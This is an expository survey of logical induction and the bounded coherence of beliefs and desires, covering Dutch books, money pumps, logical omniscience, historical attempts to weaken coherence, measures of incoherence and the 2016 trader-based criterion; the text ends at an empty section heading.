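# Logical induction and the coherence of a bounded agent's beliefs and desires

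## Why a bounded agent cannot be fully coherent

The standard theory of rational belief and choice describes agents whose beliefs and desires fit together perfectly. A bounded agent, meaning one with limited computing power, cannot have such beliefs, because it cannot work out everything that its beliefs imply. Its desires can be incoherent too, since most desires rest on beliefs about what leads to what. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a weaker standard for beliefs that a computer program can meet. It describes logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to logical and mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and proves the method's main properties. Several authors have since asked whether desires could have a weaker standard as well.

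### Credences, utilities and expected utility

The standard theory assigns numbers to both beliefs and desires. An agent's credence in a claim is its confidence in that claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, taking into account every motive the agent has, including moral scruples and bodily cravings.

Schwarz, in the course notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, combines the two in the case of someone who finds a mushroom. It may be a delicious paddy straw (credence 0.8) or a poisonous death cap (credence 0.2). A good meal has utility +1, going hungry −1, and death −100. To evaluate an act, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by the credence in the circumstances that would produce it, and adds up the products:

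EU(eat) = 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2

EU(don't eat) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1

The result is the act's expected utility, and on this theory a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility. The finder should therefore leave the mushroom alone, although it is probably edible. "Expected" means a probability-weighted average, so −19.2 is not the utility of any single outcome of eating the mushroom.

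### A Dutch book and a money pump

The theory also requires the credences to be coherent, which means that they obey the axioms of probability. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states the axioms for sentences, with P(A) for the credence in A:

1. The trivially true sentence has credence 1.
2. If A and B are logically equivalent, P(A) = P(B).
3. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

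What follows relies mainly on one consequence of the axioms, which is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). When A implies B, A is equivalent to "A and B", so P(A) = P(A and B) by the second axiom. By the third, P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A). No credence is negative, so P(B) is at least P(A).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates a breach of this rule with a person who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. Suppose the two credences are 0.6 and 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for "five or fewer". On the usual link between credences and bets, given by Pettigrew (2020) in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, someone with credence p in a claim should pay any price below p × $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. So this person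 will pay $5.90 for a ticket on "more than six" and $4.90 for a ticket on "five or fewer", $10.80 in all. If Eliot wrote seven or more novels, or five or fewer, one ticket pays $10 and the person loses 80 cents. If she wrote exactly six, neither ticket pays and the person loses the full $10.80.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The agent finds each bet acceptable, but together the bets lose it money however the world turns out. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book exactly when its credences break the axioms. Philosophers dispute whether this shows a fault in the beliefs themselves, and Pettigrew does not endorse the argument. But a parallel argument for the same conclusion does not involve money. For any credences that break the axioms, some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every possible world.

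The corresponding test for desires is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it began but with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but she prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the prestige. She therefore pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

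An academic who foresaw all three offers could avoid the loss by stopping at C, since she would know that the second swap leads to the third, which returns her to A at a cost. Gustafsson grants this and changes the order of the offers. Suppose the dean announces that he will first offer to settle on A for a fee of $20, then offer B if she declines, and then C if she declines again. If she declines all three, she keeps A for nothing. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. Declining B would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Declining the first offer therefore means getting B, and she prefers A to B even after a $20 fee, so she pays. She does so with full knowledge of the set-up, which matters to Gustafsson because he holds that losing to somebody who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

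### Empirical and logical uncertainty

A minute's thought would expose the fault in both examples, but other failures of coherence take far longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program that the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because she does not know the input, which may depend on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty. She can remove it only by looking at the coin, and Bayes' theorem then governs how her credences should change. But she may also be unsure because she has not had time to work out what the program does. It might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which she could settle without any new observation. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

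Coherent credences leave no room for uncertainty about mathematical facts. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose D is true. A coherent agent must then assign D probability 1, even if it has not computed the digit.

1. D is then a truth of arithmetic, so there is no possible case in which 1 + 1 = 2 and D is false. Hence "1 + 1 = 2" implies D.
2. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Hence P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(D).
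3. The agent is certain that 1 + 1 = 2. Hence P(D) = 1.

If D is false, the same steps apply to its negation, so P(D) = 0. A claim about a digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, not from logic alone, so Yuan starts with an agent that is certain of those axioms. For this agent, every provable sentence is equivalent to the trivially true one and therefore has a credence of 1. Giving each of the ten possible digits a credence of 1/10 seems sensible, but it is incoherent even though the credences add up to 1.

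The requirement to be certain of every logical truth is called logical omniscience. The second axiom imposes it, which is easy to miss because the equivalences that come to mind are easy ones. No bounded agent can meet this requirement. A computer can calculate the 87,653rd digit of π, but nobody has the resources to calculate the 10^100th in a reasonable time. There are also infinitely many provable sentences, so at any moment a finite agent has examined almost none of them.

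An example from Pettigrew suggests that an agent can be rational without being logically omniscient. A first-year student has just learned truth tables, which check a formula by going through every assignment of true and false to its parts, and uses one to test Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p. It seems rational for the student to be less than certain at the start and to grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. A coherent student would have been certain before drawing the table. In 1967, Hacking took up a practical version of this objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

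The Dutch book argument is also much weaker here. An agent with credence 1/10 in D will pay 99 cents for a $10 ticket on D. If D is false, it is false in every possible world, so that single purchase is a Dutch book. But only somebody who has computed the digit can tell which of the ten tickets are worthless. If Gustafsson's condition on money pumps also holds for bets, such a loss proves little against the agent. Yuan likewise thinks it is much too strong to require that a reasoner who is not omniscient be immune to all Dutch books, and the 2016 logical induction criterion requires immunity only against bettors with limited computing power.

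Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that an agent with a single set of credences cannot respect every obvious implication without also respecting the unobvious ones built from them. Take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously implies the next. If P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂), P(A₂) ≤ P(A₃) and so on, then P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), however hard it may be to see that A₁ implies Aₙ. A long calculation of a digit of π, written out in small steps, is such a chain. An agent that started from a certainty and respected every step would already be certain of the digit. Dropping the probability axioms altogether is no better, since it would permit more confidence in "it is sunny and windy" than in "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo propose representing one mind by several coherent sets of credences, each for different circumstances, and suggest that its values could divide in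 the same way.

### How the fault spreads to desires

Expected utility takes credences as its input, so whatever is wrong with the credences passes into it. Schwarz, in the chapter *Utility* of the same notes, extends utilities from outcomes to claims of any kind. The resulting number is the claim's desirability, the value that the agent expects if the claim is true. Two rules govern it. Logically equivalent claims have the same desirability. And if A and B cannot both be true, and the agent does not rule out both, then

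U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B),

where P(A | A or B) is the credence in A on the supposition that one of the two is true. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, discovered this rule in the 1960s. Suppose a picnic in Alder Park is worth 10 to you and one in Buckeye Park 4, and Alder is three times as likely. Then the news that it will be in one of the two is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. An agent's desirabilities are coherent when they satisfy this arithmetic.

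Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and an agent cares only about money, with each dollar worth one unit of utility. One contract pays $100 if that digit is even, and another pays $100 unconditionally. They pay the same in every possible world, so under the standard theory they are the same option described in two ways, worth $100. But if the agent has not computed the digit and gives "even" a credence of 1/2, it values the first at $50 and the second at $100. It will therefore pay $49 to exchange the first for the second, even though the two are equivalent. This makes the agent vulnerable to a money pump, though only a trader who has computed the digit can be sure of running it.

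The same problem arises in planning. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) lists intractable planning problems, along with remote digits of π, as cases where it is unrealistic to assume omniscience. A chess player who knows the rules and the position has all the information needed to determine whether a certain knight move forces mate in twelve. She may still rank "this knight move" well below "the move that forces mate in twelve" even when they are the same move.

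Assuming that an agent is logically omniscient can reverse the ranking of its options, so the idealisation is not as harmless as a frictionless plane. Elga and Rayo give an example. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. The answer is on a note within easy reach, and Watson may clearly look at it. Suppose survival is worth 100, death is worth 0, and the effort of looking subtracts 1. If Watson is certain of every logical truth, he expects 100 from answering at once and 99 from looking first, so looking is a mistake. If he instead has a credence of 1/2 in his best guess, he expects 50 from answering at once and still 99 from looking, so looking is better.

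### Having attitudes and ascribing them

In all these cases the agent itself holds the numbers, calculates with them and could revise them. Making its attitudes coherent, or as nearly coherent as it can manage, is a problem for its designer, or for the agent when it reflects. An observer who sees only behaviour has to find credences and utilities that make sense of what the agent does. Schwarz connects this task with the question of what beliefs and desires ultimately are. If a person is a large swarm of particles, what about the swarm makes it true that it believes in extraterrestrial life? One answer is that to have certain beliefs and desires is to act in a way that would make sense given them. On that view, there is nothing more to an agent's beliefs and desires than what an observer describes by ascribing them correctly.

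An observer inferring an agent's beliefs and desires from its behaviour can easily make them coherent. As Schwarz notes, no pattern of behaviour can by itself violate the rule of maximising expected utility, because one can always suppose a basic desire to behave in just that way. Perhaps the academic with the three contracts likes giving $20 notes to deans. Only outside knowledge can rule out these explanations, such as the safe assumption that players at a world chess tournament want to win. With a bounded agent, the observer must also decide how much logic the agent knows. Someone who assumed Watson was omniscient would have to explain his glance at the note by a fondness for notes, when an ordinary wish to stay alive explains it. Logical induction began with the agent's own credences, while recent attempts to infer preferences from behaviour take up the observer's task.

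For both beliefs and desires, the question is whether an agent that will never be coherent can become less incoherent in a principled way. Some ways of reducing incoherence are not principled. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that assigns 100% probability both to the claim that a certain program outputs 0 and to the claim that it outputs 1, and corrects itself only after running the program. This removes its errors one at a time, but its credences are worthless until the program has run. A principled method for beliefs would have to constrain credences before a proof is available and include some account of what makes one incoherent state better than another. Measures of incoherence address the second requirement.

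Desires pose an extra difficulty. A derived desire, such as wanting a hammer in order to hang a picture, improves as the beliefs behind it improve. But David Hume held that basic desires are not subject to evidence or argument, and if he was right, an agent will never find a theorem that corrects one, however long it thinks.

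## Attempts to weaken coherence, 1950 to 2015

### Hacking's axioms and Eells's objection

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem of logical omniscience back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1950 Good proposed a condition weaker than coherence for reasoners who have not yet drawn every inference, and he wanted a method that a machine could use to assign credences. In 1967 Savage added that a reasoner with no better evidence should give a mathematical claim a credence equal to the rate at which similar claims are true, so each possible value of a remote digit of π gets about 1/10. He also wanted the theory to account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

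In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published the same year, Hacking proposed a new set of axioms, which Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990). One can state the usual axioms in terms of logical possibility. A sentence has credence 1 if its negation is not logically possible, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B if they cannot both be true. Hacking replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for you if you do not know that it is false. His axioms therefore require credence 1 only for what you know, and they require you to add credences only when you know that two sentences exclude each other.

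Hacking's approach works only with a strict notion of knowledge. In his account, a person can know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule that leads from these to q, yet not know q because he has never put them together. If knowledge automatically extended to q, anyone who knew the axioms of logic would know every theorem, and the approach would again assume logical omniscience.

Hacking also revised the Dutch book argument. Eells notes that the bookie in the classical version can win with no more factual knowledge than the agent, because one extra logical fact, such as a digit of π, is enough. Hacking treated logical knowledge like factual knowledge and allowed only bookies who know no more of either than the agent does. Eells objects that this requires too little. If the agent has not noticed an incoherence, then neither has any permitted bookie, so the theory requires only that the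 agent not know that she is incoherent. Someone could have a credence of 0.7 in each of two plainly incompatible sentences and be blameless as long as she never compared them.

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed a reasoner who must be certain of every tautology, meaning every sentence that a truth table would show to be true, but may be unsure whether a theory T implies some evidence E. Garber wanted to explain how Einstein's theory could gain support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. If E is already certain, learning E again cannot raise the credence in T, but discovering that T implies E might. Eells objects that Garber's reasoner must be certain of tautologies too long for anyone to recognise, yet may doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F", which is not a tautology in this narrow sense.

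Richard Jeffrey gave conditions under which discovering that T implies E must raise an agent's credence in T. One was that her credence in T should not fall when she learns only that T implies either E or its negation. Eells showed that an ordinary agent can violate this condition. Suppose she is certain of E, has a credence of 0.6 in T, and finds it equally likely that T implies E and that T implies not-E. If T implies not-E, then T is false, so learning that one of the two implications holds must lower her credence in T from 0.6 to at most 0.5.

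Eells concluded that the line should follow the complexity of logical facts, or that rationality should come in degrees depending on where the line falls for a given agent. He did not supply a measure of complexity. The 2016 criterion, which limits the bettors' computing time, can be one way to draw such a line.

### How much consistency belief requires

Hacking and Eells assumed that the agent has beliefs and asked what makes them rational. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires at all. He answers that it must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires. He rejects a weaker condition, which requires only a willingness to affirm what one believes and no rationality, because knowing someone's beliefs would then not help us predict her actions, as it regularly does.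 He also rejects the stricter condition that a believer must take every action that seems appropriate, since no human being meets it and so none would have beliefs.

Similar conditions follow for inference and consistency. Someone who lives below a dam, wants to survive, and believes "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining" must be able to draw some useful conclusions, such as that the dam will break. If she never drew any, it would make no sense to credit her with the beliefs. She must also remove some of the inconsistencies that arise among her beliefs. Cherniak adds that she must avoid enough inappropriate actions, because a creature that acted at random would eventually do something that fit any set of beliefs.

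The philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked what could determine a standard of rationality short of perfection. Cherniak answers that psychology can. Some inferences are harder for people than others, and failing to make an easy one counts more heavily against having the belief. It also matters whether the person is thinking of both premises at once. People store beliefs in compartments and recall them in different situations, so they may never think of two conflicting beliefs together.

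Cherniak applies this to preferences too. Donald Davidson had doubted that anything could convince us that a man prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. Cherniak thinks the assumption behind this doubt is false, since inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation of what people say and do. He also holds that it would be irrational for a creature with limited time to try to remove every inconsistency, because the creature nearly always has something better to do.

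His threshold is deliberately vague, and it gives no guidance on credences because it treats belief as all-or-nothing. But it shows that incoherence alone is no reason to deny that a bounded agent has real beliefs and desires.

### Coherence as a limit

Another approach keeps coherence as the goal but lets the reasoner move toward it over time. The logician Haim Gaifman defined this goal for sentences of a formal language in 1964. In a version based on proof, an assignment of credences to the sentences of arithmetic is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms and gives credence 1 to every sentence that the axioms of arithmetic prove.

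A coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences is equivalent to a probability distribution over consistent complete theories. A theory is complete if it contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. P(A) is the probability that a theory drawn from this distribution contains A.

In 2012 Abram Demski described a way to run the lottery by drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that is consistent with the axioms and with the sentences already kept. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later variant that draws programs instead of sentences. An algorithm can approximate the resulting credences by assuming a set of sentences is consistent until it finds a contradiction, and then revising.

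In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out a serious weakness in this process. Its limit is a coherent probability assignment, which gives probability 1 to the correct output of every computation that finishes. A reasoner's uncertainty about these computations can therefore be represented only by the approximations before the limit, and convergence guarantees little about them.

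### A reasoner that describes its own credences

Arithmetic can encode sentences as numbers, so a reasoner with credences about arithmetic can have credences about its own credences. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that perfect self-knowledge then leads to contradiction. A theory of credence becomes inconsistent if it gives everything provable credence 1 and also holds that whoever is certain of a sentence is certain of being certain. The proof adapts the liar paradox to probability, using a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "the credence in L is not 1".

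1. Suppose the credence in L is 1. By the added principle, the reasoner is certain that the credence in L is 1. This is equivalent to not-L, so the reasoner is certain of both L and not-L, which is impossible.
2. Hence the credence in L is not 1. This is equivalent to L, so the argument has proved L, and everything provable has credence 1. That contradicts the previous sentence but one.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a slightly weaker kind of self-knowledge that is consistent. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which shows that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. The four authors added a symbol for P to the language and required, for every sentence A and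 all fractions a and b, that

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The reasoner thus knows its own credences to any finite precision, but never exactly. This blocks the paradox. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were 0.8, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and therefore that it is below 1. It would then be certain of G, which contradicts P(G) = 0.8. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) = 1. The reasoner is certain that P(G) is below 1, but also that it is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on. Any finite set of these claims is consistent. The reasoner is wrong about its credence in G, but the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

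The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each coherent assignment P has a set of coherent assignments that describe it correctly in the sense above. The theorem guarantees that at least one P belongs to its own set, but it gives no way to compute such a P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses the same question for a language without the added symbol, where a formula must define P.

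### What a computable method must give up

Gaifman had also proposed a condition on learning. As a reasoner sees more and more instances of a true generalisation, its credence in the generalisation should approach 1. This seems a modest demand, but at a workshop in July 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved that it conflicts with others that seem equally modest. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result. In the account that Garrabrant and colleagues give, no method can satisfy all of the following:

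- A program computes the successive credences.
- The credence in every true generalisation approaches 1, if one can check each instance by computation.
- The method is not dogmatic: no credence settles at 0 or 1 unless the sentence has a disproof or a proof.
- The limiting credences satisfy a weak form of coherence.

A self-referential sentence shows why. Let Pₙ(A) be the credence in A on day n, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "for every k there is a day n after day k on which Pₙ(S) < 1/k".

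1. Suppose S is false. Then for some k, Pₙ(S) is at least 1/k on every day after day k. Call this claim C.
2. A program computes the credences, so one can check C day by day. C is therefore a true generalisation of the required kind, and the credence in C approaches 1.
3. C and S are incompatible, so the credence in S approaches 0. But by C it never falls below 1/k after day k. This is a contradiction, so S is true.
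4. Since S is true, the credence in S falls below 1/k on some later day, for every k. If it settles at all, it settles at 0.

The reasoner becomes certain that a true sentence is false. In logic, a generalisation like C is a Π1 sentence, and a sentence of the form "for every k there is an n", like S, is a Π2 sentence. According to the abstract that MIRI published, some short true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low limiting credences. A computable method has to drop one of the other requirements, and logical induction drops Gaifman's condition on learning.

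Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, clarify the drawback of keeping coherence. Hilary Putnam had wanted a system of inductive logic that covered a language rich enough for science and had credences a learning machine could use. Mercier and colleagues study a closely related condition of Gaifman's, which requires the credence in "some number is F" to equal the limit of the credences in "0 is F, or 1 is F, …, or n is F" as n grows. They prove that a coherent assignment over arithmetic that satisfies this condition gives credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood.

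Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows why. If it is true, each instance is provable and has credence 1, so the credence in a counterexample among the first n numbers is 0 for every n. The limit of these credences is also 0, so the conjecture has credence 1. If it is false, a counterexample is provable and the conjecture has credence 0. The same reasoning extends step by step to sentences of any complexity, so each sentence has credence 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such credences, so no program can compute them.

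Dropping Gaifman's condition helps, but not enough to satisfy Putnam. Mercier and colleagues build a coherent assignment that a program can approach in the limit, by going through all sentences in order and adding each one that is consistent with those already added. Weighted averages of several such assignments give credences between 0 and 1. They also prove that no program can compute a coherent assignment outright. If one could, a program could also go through the sentences and keep either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that has positive credence together with everything kept so far. The result would be a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic that a program could list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

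Mercier and colleagues admit that this last result is perhaps not surprising, but they conclude that credences a program can reach only in the limit are useless to finite beings, because nobody can tell at any stage how close the current values are to that limit. They note that statisticians also rely on limits, but with some assurance about how fast their estimates converge. Their theorem does not exclude a computable sequence of credences that converges to a coherent limit, as long as each member of the sequence is incoherent somewhere. One therefore needs some way to compare incoherent credences.

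### Measuring incoherence

In work published around 2000, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used the Dutch book to measure how incoherent an agent's beliefs are. The size of a sure loss is not an adequate measure by itself, since doubling the bets doubles the loss. They therefore divided the guaranteed loss by the amount staked and looked for the set of bets that maximizes this ratio. They considered several ways of counting the stake, the simplest of which is to add up what the tickets could pay.

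The George Eliot example, with credences of 0.6 in "more than six novels" and 0.5 in "more than five", shows how to compute the rate of guaranteed loss. A bookie sells the person a $10 ticket on "more than six" for $6 and buys from her a $10 ticket on "more than five" for $5, which leaves her $1 down. If Eliot wrote seven or more novels, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If Eliot wrote five or fewer, neither ticket pays. If Eliot wrote exactly six, the person loses a further $10. She is therefore certain to lose at least $1 on tickets with a total face value of $20, a rate of 0.05.

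No bookie can guarantee her a loss of more than 5 cents per dollar of payout. This is because her credences would be coherent if she moved both to 0.55, so no set of bets at those prices could guarantee a loss, and each of her actual prices differs from 0.55 by only 5 cents.

Julia Staffel argued in 2015 that a measure should capture how incoherent a person's credences are overall. The rate above does not, because adding a second, equally incoherent pair of credences about another novelist would leave it at 0.05. If the bookie may instead place one bet of up to $1 on each claim, and the losses are added up, the total is 10 cents for the first pair alone and 20 cents for both pairs.

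With Glauber De Bona, Staffel has also argued that it is worth approaching coherence even for someone who will never reach it, provided she approaches it in the right way. Suppose the person above moves halfway towards the nearest coherent credences, from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.575 and 0.525. Her guaranteed loss per dollar falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Her credences also become more accurate whatever the truth is, if one measures error by the squared distance of each credence from 1 (for a true claim) or 0 (for a false one):

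| Novels Eliot wrote | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more | 0.410 | 0.406 |
| Exactly six | 0.610 | 0.556 |
| Five or fewer | 0.610 | 0.606 |

The direction of the move matters, because credences of 0.1 and 0.2 would be perfectly coherent but would have an error of 1.45 if Eliot wrote seven novels.

A further difficulty for a bounded agent is that the score depends on which logical relations one counts. The agent with a credence of 1/10 in each possible value of a remote digit of π scores 0.9 when measured against everything that arithmetic implies, since a bookie who has computed the digit can buy a $10 ticket on the correct value for $1. An agent that picked a value at random and was certain of it would score 0 if it were right. Both agents score 0 when measured only against the fact that exactly one of the ten values is correct. Someone still has to decide which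 logical facts the agent should be able to see, which is the distinction Eells wanted to make.

Economists have a similar measure for preferences. In 2011, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced the money pump index, which measures how far a consumer's purchases are from fitting any consistent set of preferences. Suppose that bread costs $2 and cheese $1 in the first week, and a shopper buys four loaves and two cheeses for $10. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two loaves and four cheeses, again for $10. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $8, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. A trader who bought each basket in the week when it cost $8, and sold it to her in the week when she pays $10 for it, would make $4. The index is this profit divided by her total spending of $20, or 0.2. When the three economists applied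 the index to records of household food purchases, they found many violations, but most were mild.

The index measures how inconsistent the shopper's choices are, but it gives no reason to change one preference rather than the other. She could reduce it to 0 by always favouring bread or by always favouring cheese. With credences, by contrast, the right kind of step towards coherence also brings a person closer to the truth.

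## The 2016 criterion and the algorithm that meets it

To measure incoherence, somebody must decide which logical facts count against an agent. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bettors instead of listing the facts. Every day, their reasoner must buy and sell bets at its own credences with every betting strategy that a program can work out in reasonable time. An error counts against the reasoner if one of these strategies can use it to make money without limit. Their main theorem is that a program can set credences that no such strategy can exploit.

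### Prices, proofs and worlds

The reasoner's credences serve as prices. Each sentence A has a share worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. A credence of 0.75 in A commits the reasoner to buying or selling these shares at 75 cents. A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence a fraction from 0 to 1, and a market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. Pₙ(A) is both the price of A on day n and the reasoner's credence in A that day.

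In the market the theorem provides, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any given day. One can picture the reasoner's credences as a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. Because the credences are written out, one can distinguish what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more effort.

The sentences can be about any computation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers a program that can read another program's source code and must decide whether to cooperate with it. The first program may have no proof of what the other will do, but a market can put a price on "the other program cooperates" while the search for a proof continues.

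The proofs come from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. Dₙ holds the sentences proved by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a common set of axioms for the whole numbers.

A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence, even a contradictory one. It is propositionally consistent with Dₙ if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and handles "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives correctly. The set of these worlds is PC(Dₙ), and Garrabrant and colleagues informally call what such worlds allow "plausible" on day n. Apart from the connectives, these worlds need not respect the structure or meaning of sentences. From the deductive process alone, the reasoner might learn on a given day that sentence 92305 or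 sentence 19666 is true and that sentence 8517 is false, but not what those sentences mean.

This test is much weaker than logical consistency. Some plausible worlds contradict arithmetic, and they remain plausible until the deductive process produces theorems that exclude them. But a program can apply the test. For any finite set of sentences, it can use a truth table to find which assignments Dₙ still allows, whereas no program can tell in general whether an assignment is consistent with everything arithmetic implies.

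### Traders and the need for continuity

A trading strategy for day n is an order to buy and sell shares at that day's prices. One can write it as

Tₙ = x₁ · (A₁ − Pₙ(A₁)) + … + xₖ · (Aₖ − Pₙ(Aₖ)),

where each term means "buy x shares of A at today's price" and a negative x means selling. Suppose "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader with a grasp of arithmetic and some doubts about Goldbach might buy four shares of the first, sell three of the second and sell one of the third. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so it spends $2.47. By the reasoner's own credences the shares it gains are worth exactly what it spent, so the reasoner regards every trade as fair.

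The quantities x can be fixed numbers or formulas that refer to the prices of day n and earlier days. These formulas can combine prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and division by any value that is at least 1. For example, a strategy could buy the cheaper of A and "not not A" and sell the more expensive one, each in an amount equal to the difference between their prices.

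A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write down Tₙ in time polynomial in n, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The program may therefore run longer each day. It writes Tₙ before the day's prices are known, as a formula that determines how the trader will respond to them.

Formulas built in this way are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices changes the order as little as one likes. Traders are restricted to such formulas because the algorithm will choose prices by looking at what the traders would do, which itself depends on the prices. Let C be the sentence "today's price of C is below 50 cents". C is true if its price is below 50 cents, and otherwise it is false and its shares are worthless. Without the restriction, a trader could buy one share when the price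 is below 50 cents and sell one when it is not, and would make money at every price.

A continuous trader cannot do this. If it buys at some price and sells at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. For example, a trader that buys 0.5 − p shares when the price is p does nothing at a price of 0.5. A continuous trader can use soft thresholds, such as selling nothing while a price is below 0.70, a full share once it is above 0.75, and a proportionate amount in between, but it can never jump from one order to another at an exact price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to seeing the prices with finite precision. The self-describing reasoner of 2013 avoided the liar paradox in a similar way, by knowing its own credences only to within a margin.

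### Exploitation and the criterion

To value a trader's position at the end of day n, one chooses a world W, counts $1 for every share of a sentence that is true in W, subtracts $1 for every such share it has sold, and adds the net cash from its trades. The result is W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). The trader exploits the market relative to the deductive process D if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W in PC(Dₙ) }

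has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, there is some amount that it never stands to lose more than, and no amount that caps what it stands to win.

A simple case is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share a day. The deductive process proves the sentence on day t. Before then, some plausible worlds make the shares worthless, so the trader could be down by 50 cents for each day so far. From day t on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader is up by 50 cents for each day it has traded. Its possible losses never exceed 50 cents times t, while its winnings grow without bound.

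The lower limit excludes traders that make money only by taking ever larger risks. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60 cents, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It profits on each batch, but it could be down by $378 while it holds the third and by $3,778 while it holds the fourth. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the market.

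A trader can profit from shares in sentences that are never proved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the deductive process contains "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The upper limit on a trader's winnings is set by the most favourable plausible world, so a trader can exploit a market without ever being certain of a profit, as long as its possible winnings grow without limit and its possible losses do not.

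The logical induction criterion can now be stated in one sentence:

**A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.**

A market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor. The existence theorem is that for every deductive process there is a program that produces one.

This criterion is much more lenient than the classical Dutch book argument. A trader may win a sure million dollars, and the reasoner still passes if the winnings have a ceiling. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shortened account of the same work, that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. One could admit only traders whose running time grows with n or with n². The resulting market would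 be quicker to compute but would miss more patterns. The designer therefore draws the line that Eells asked for by choosing the time limit.

### Selling two claims that cannot both be true

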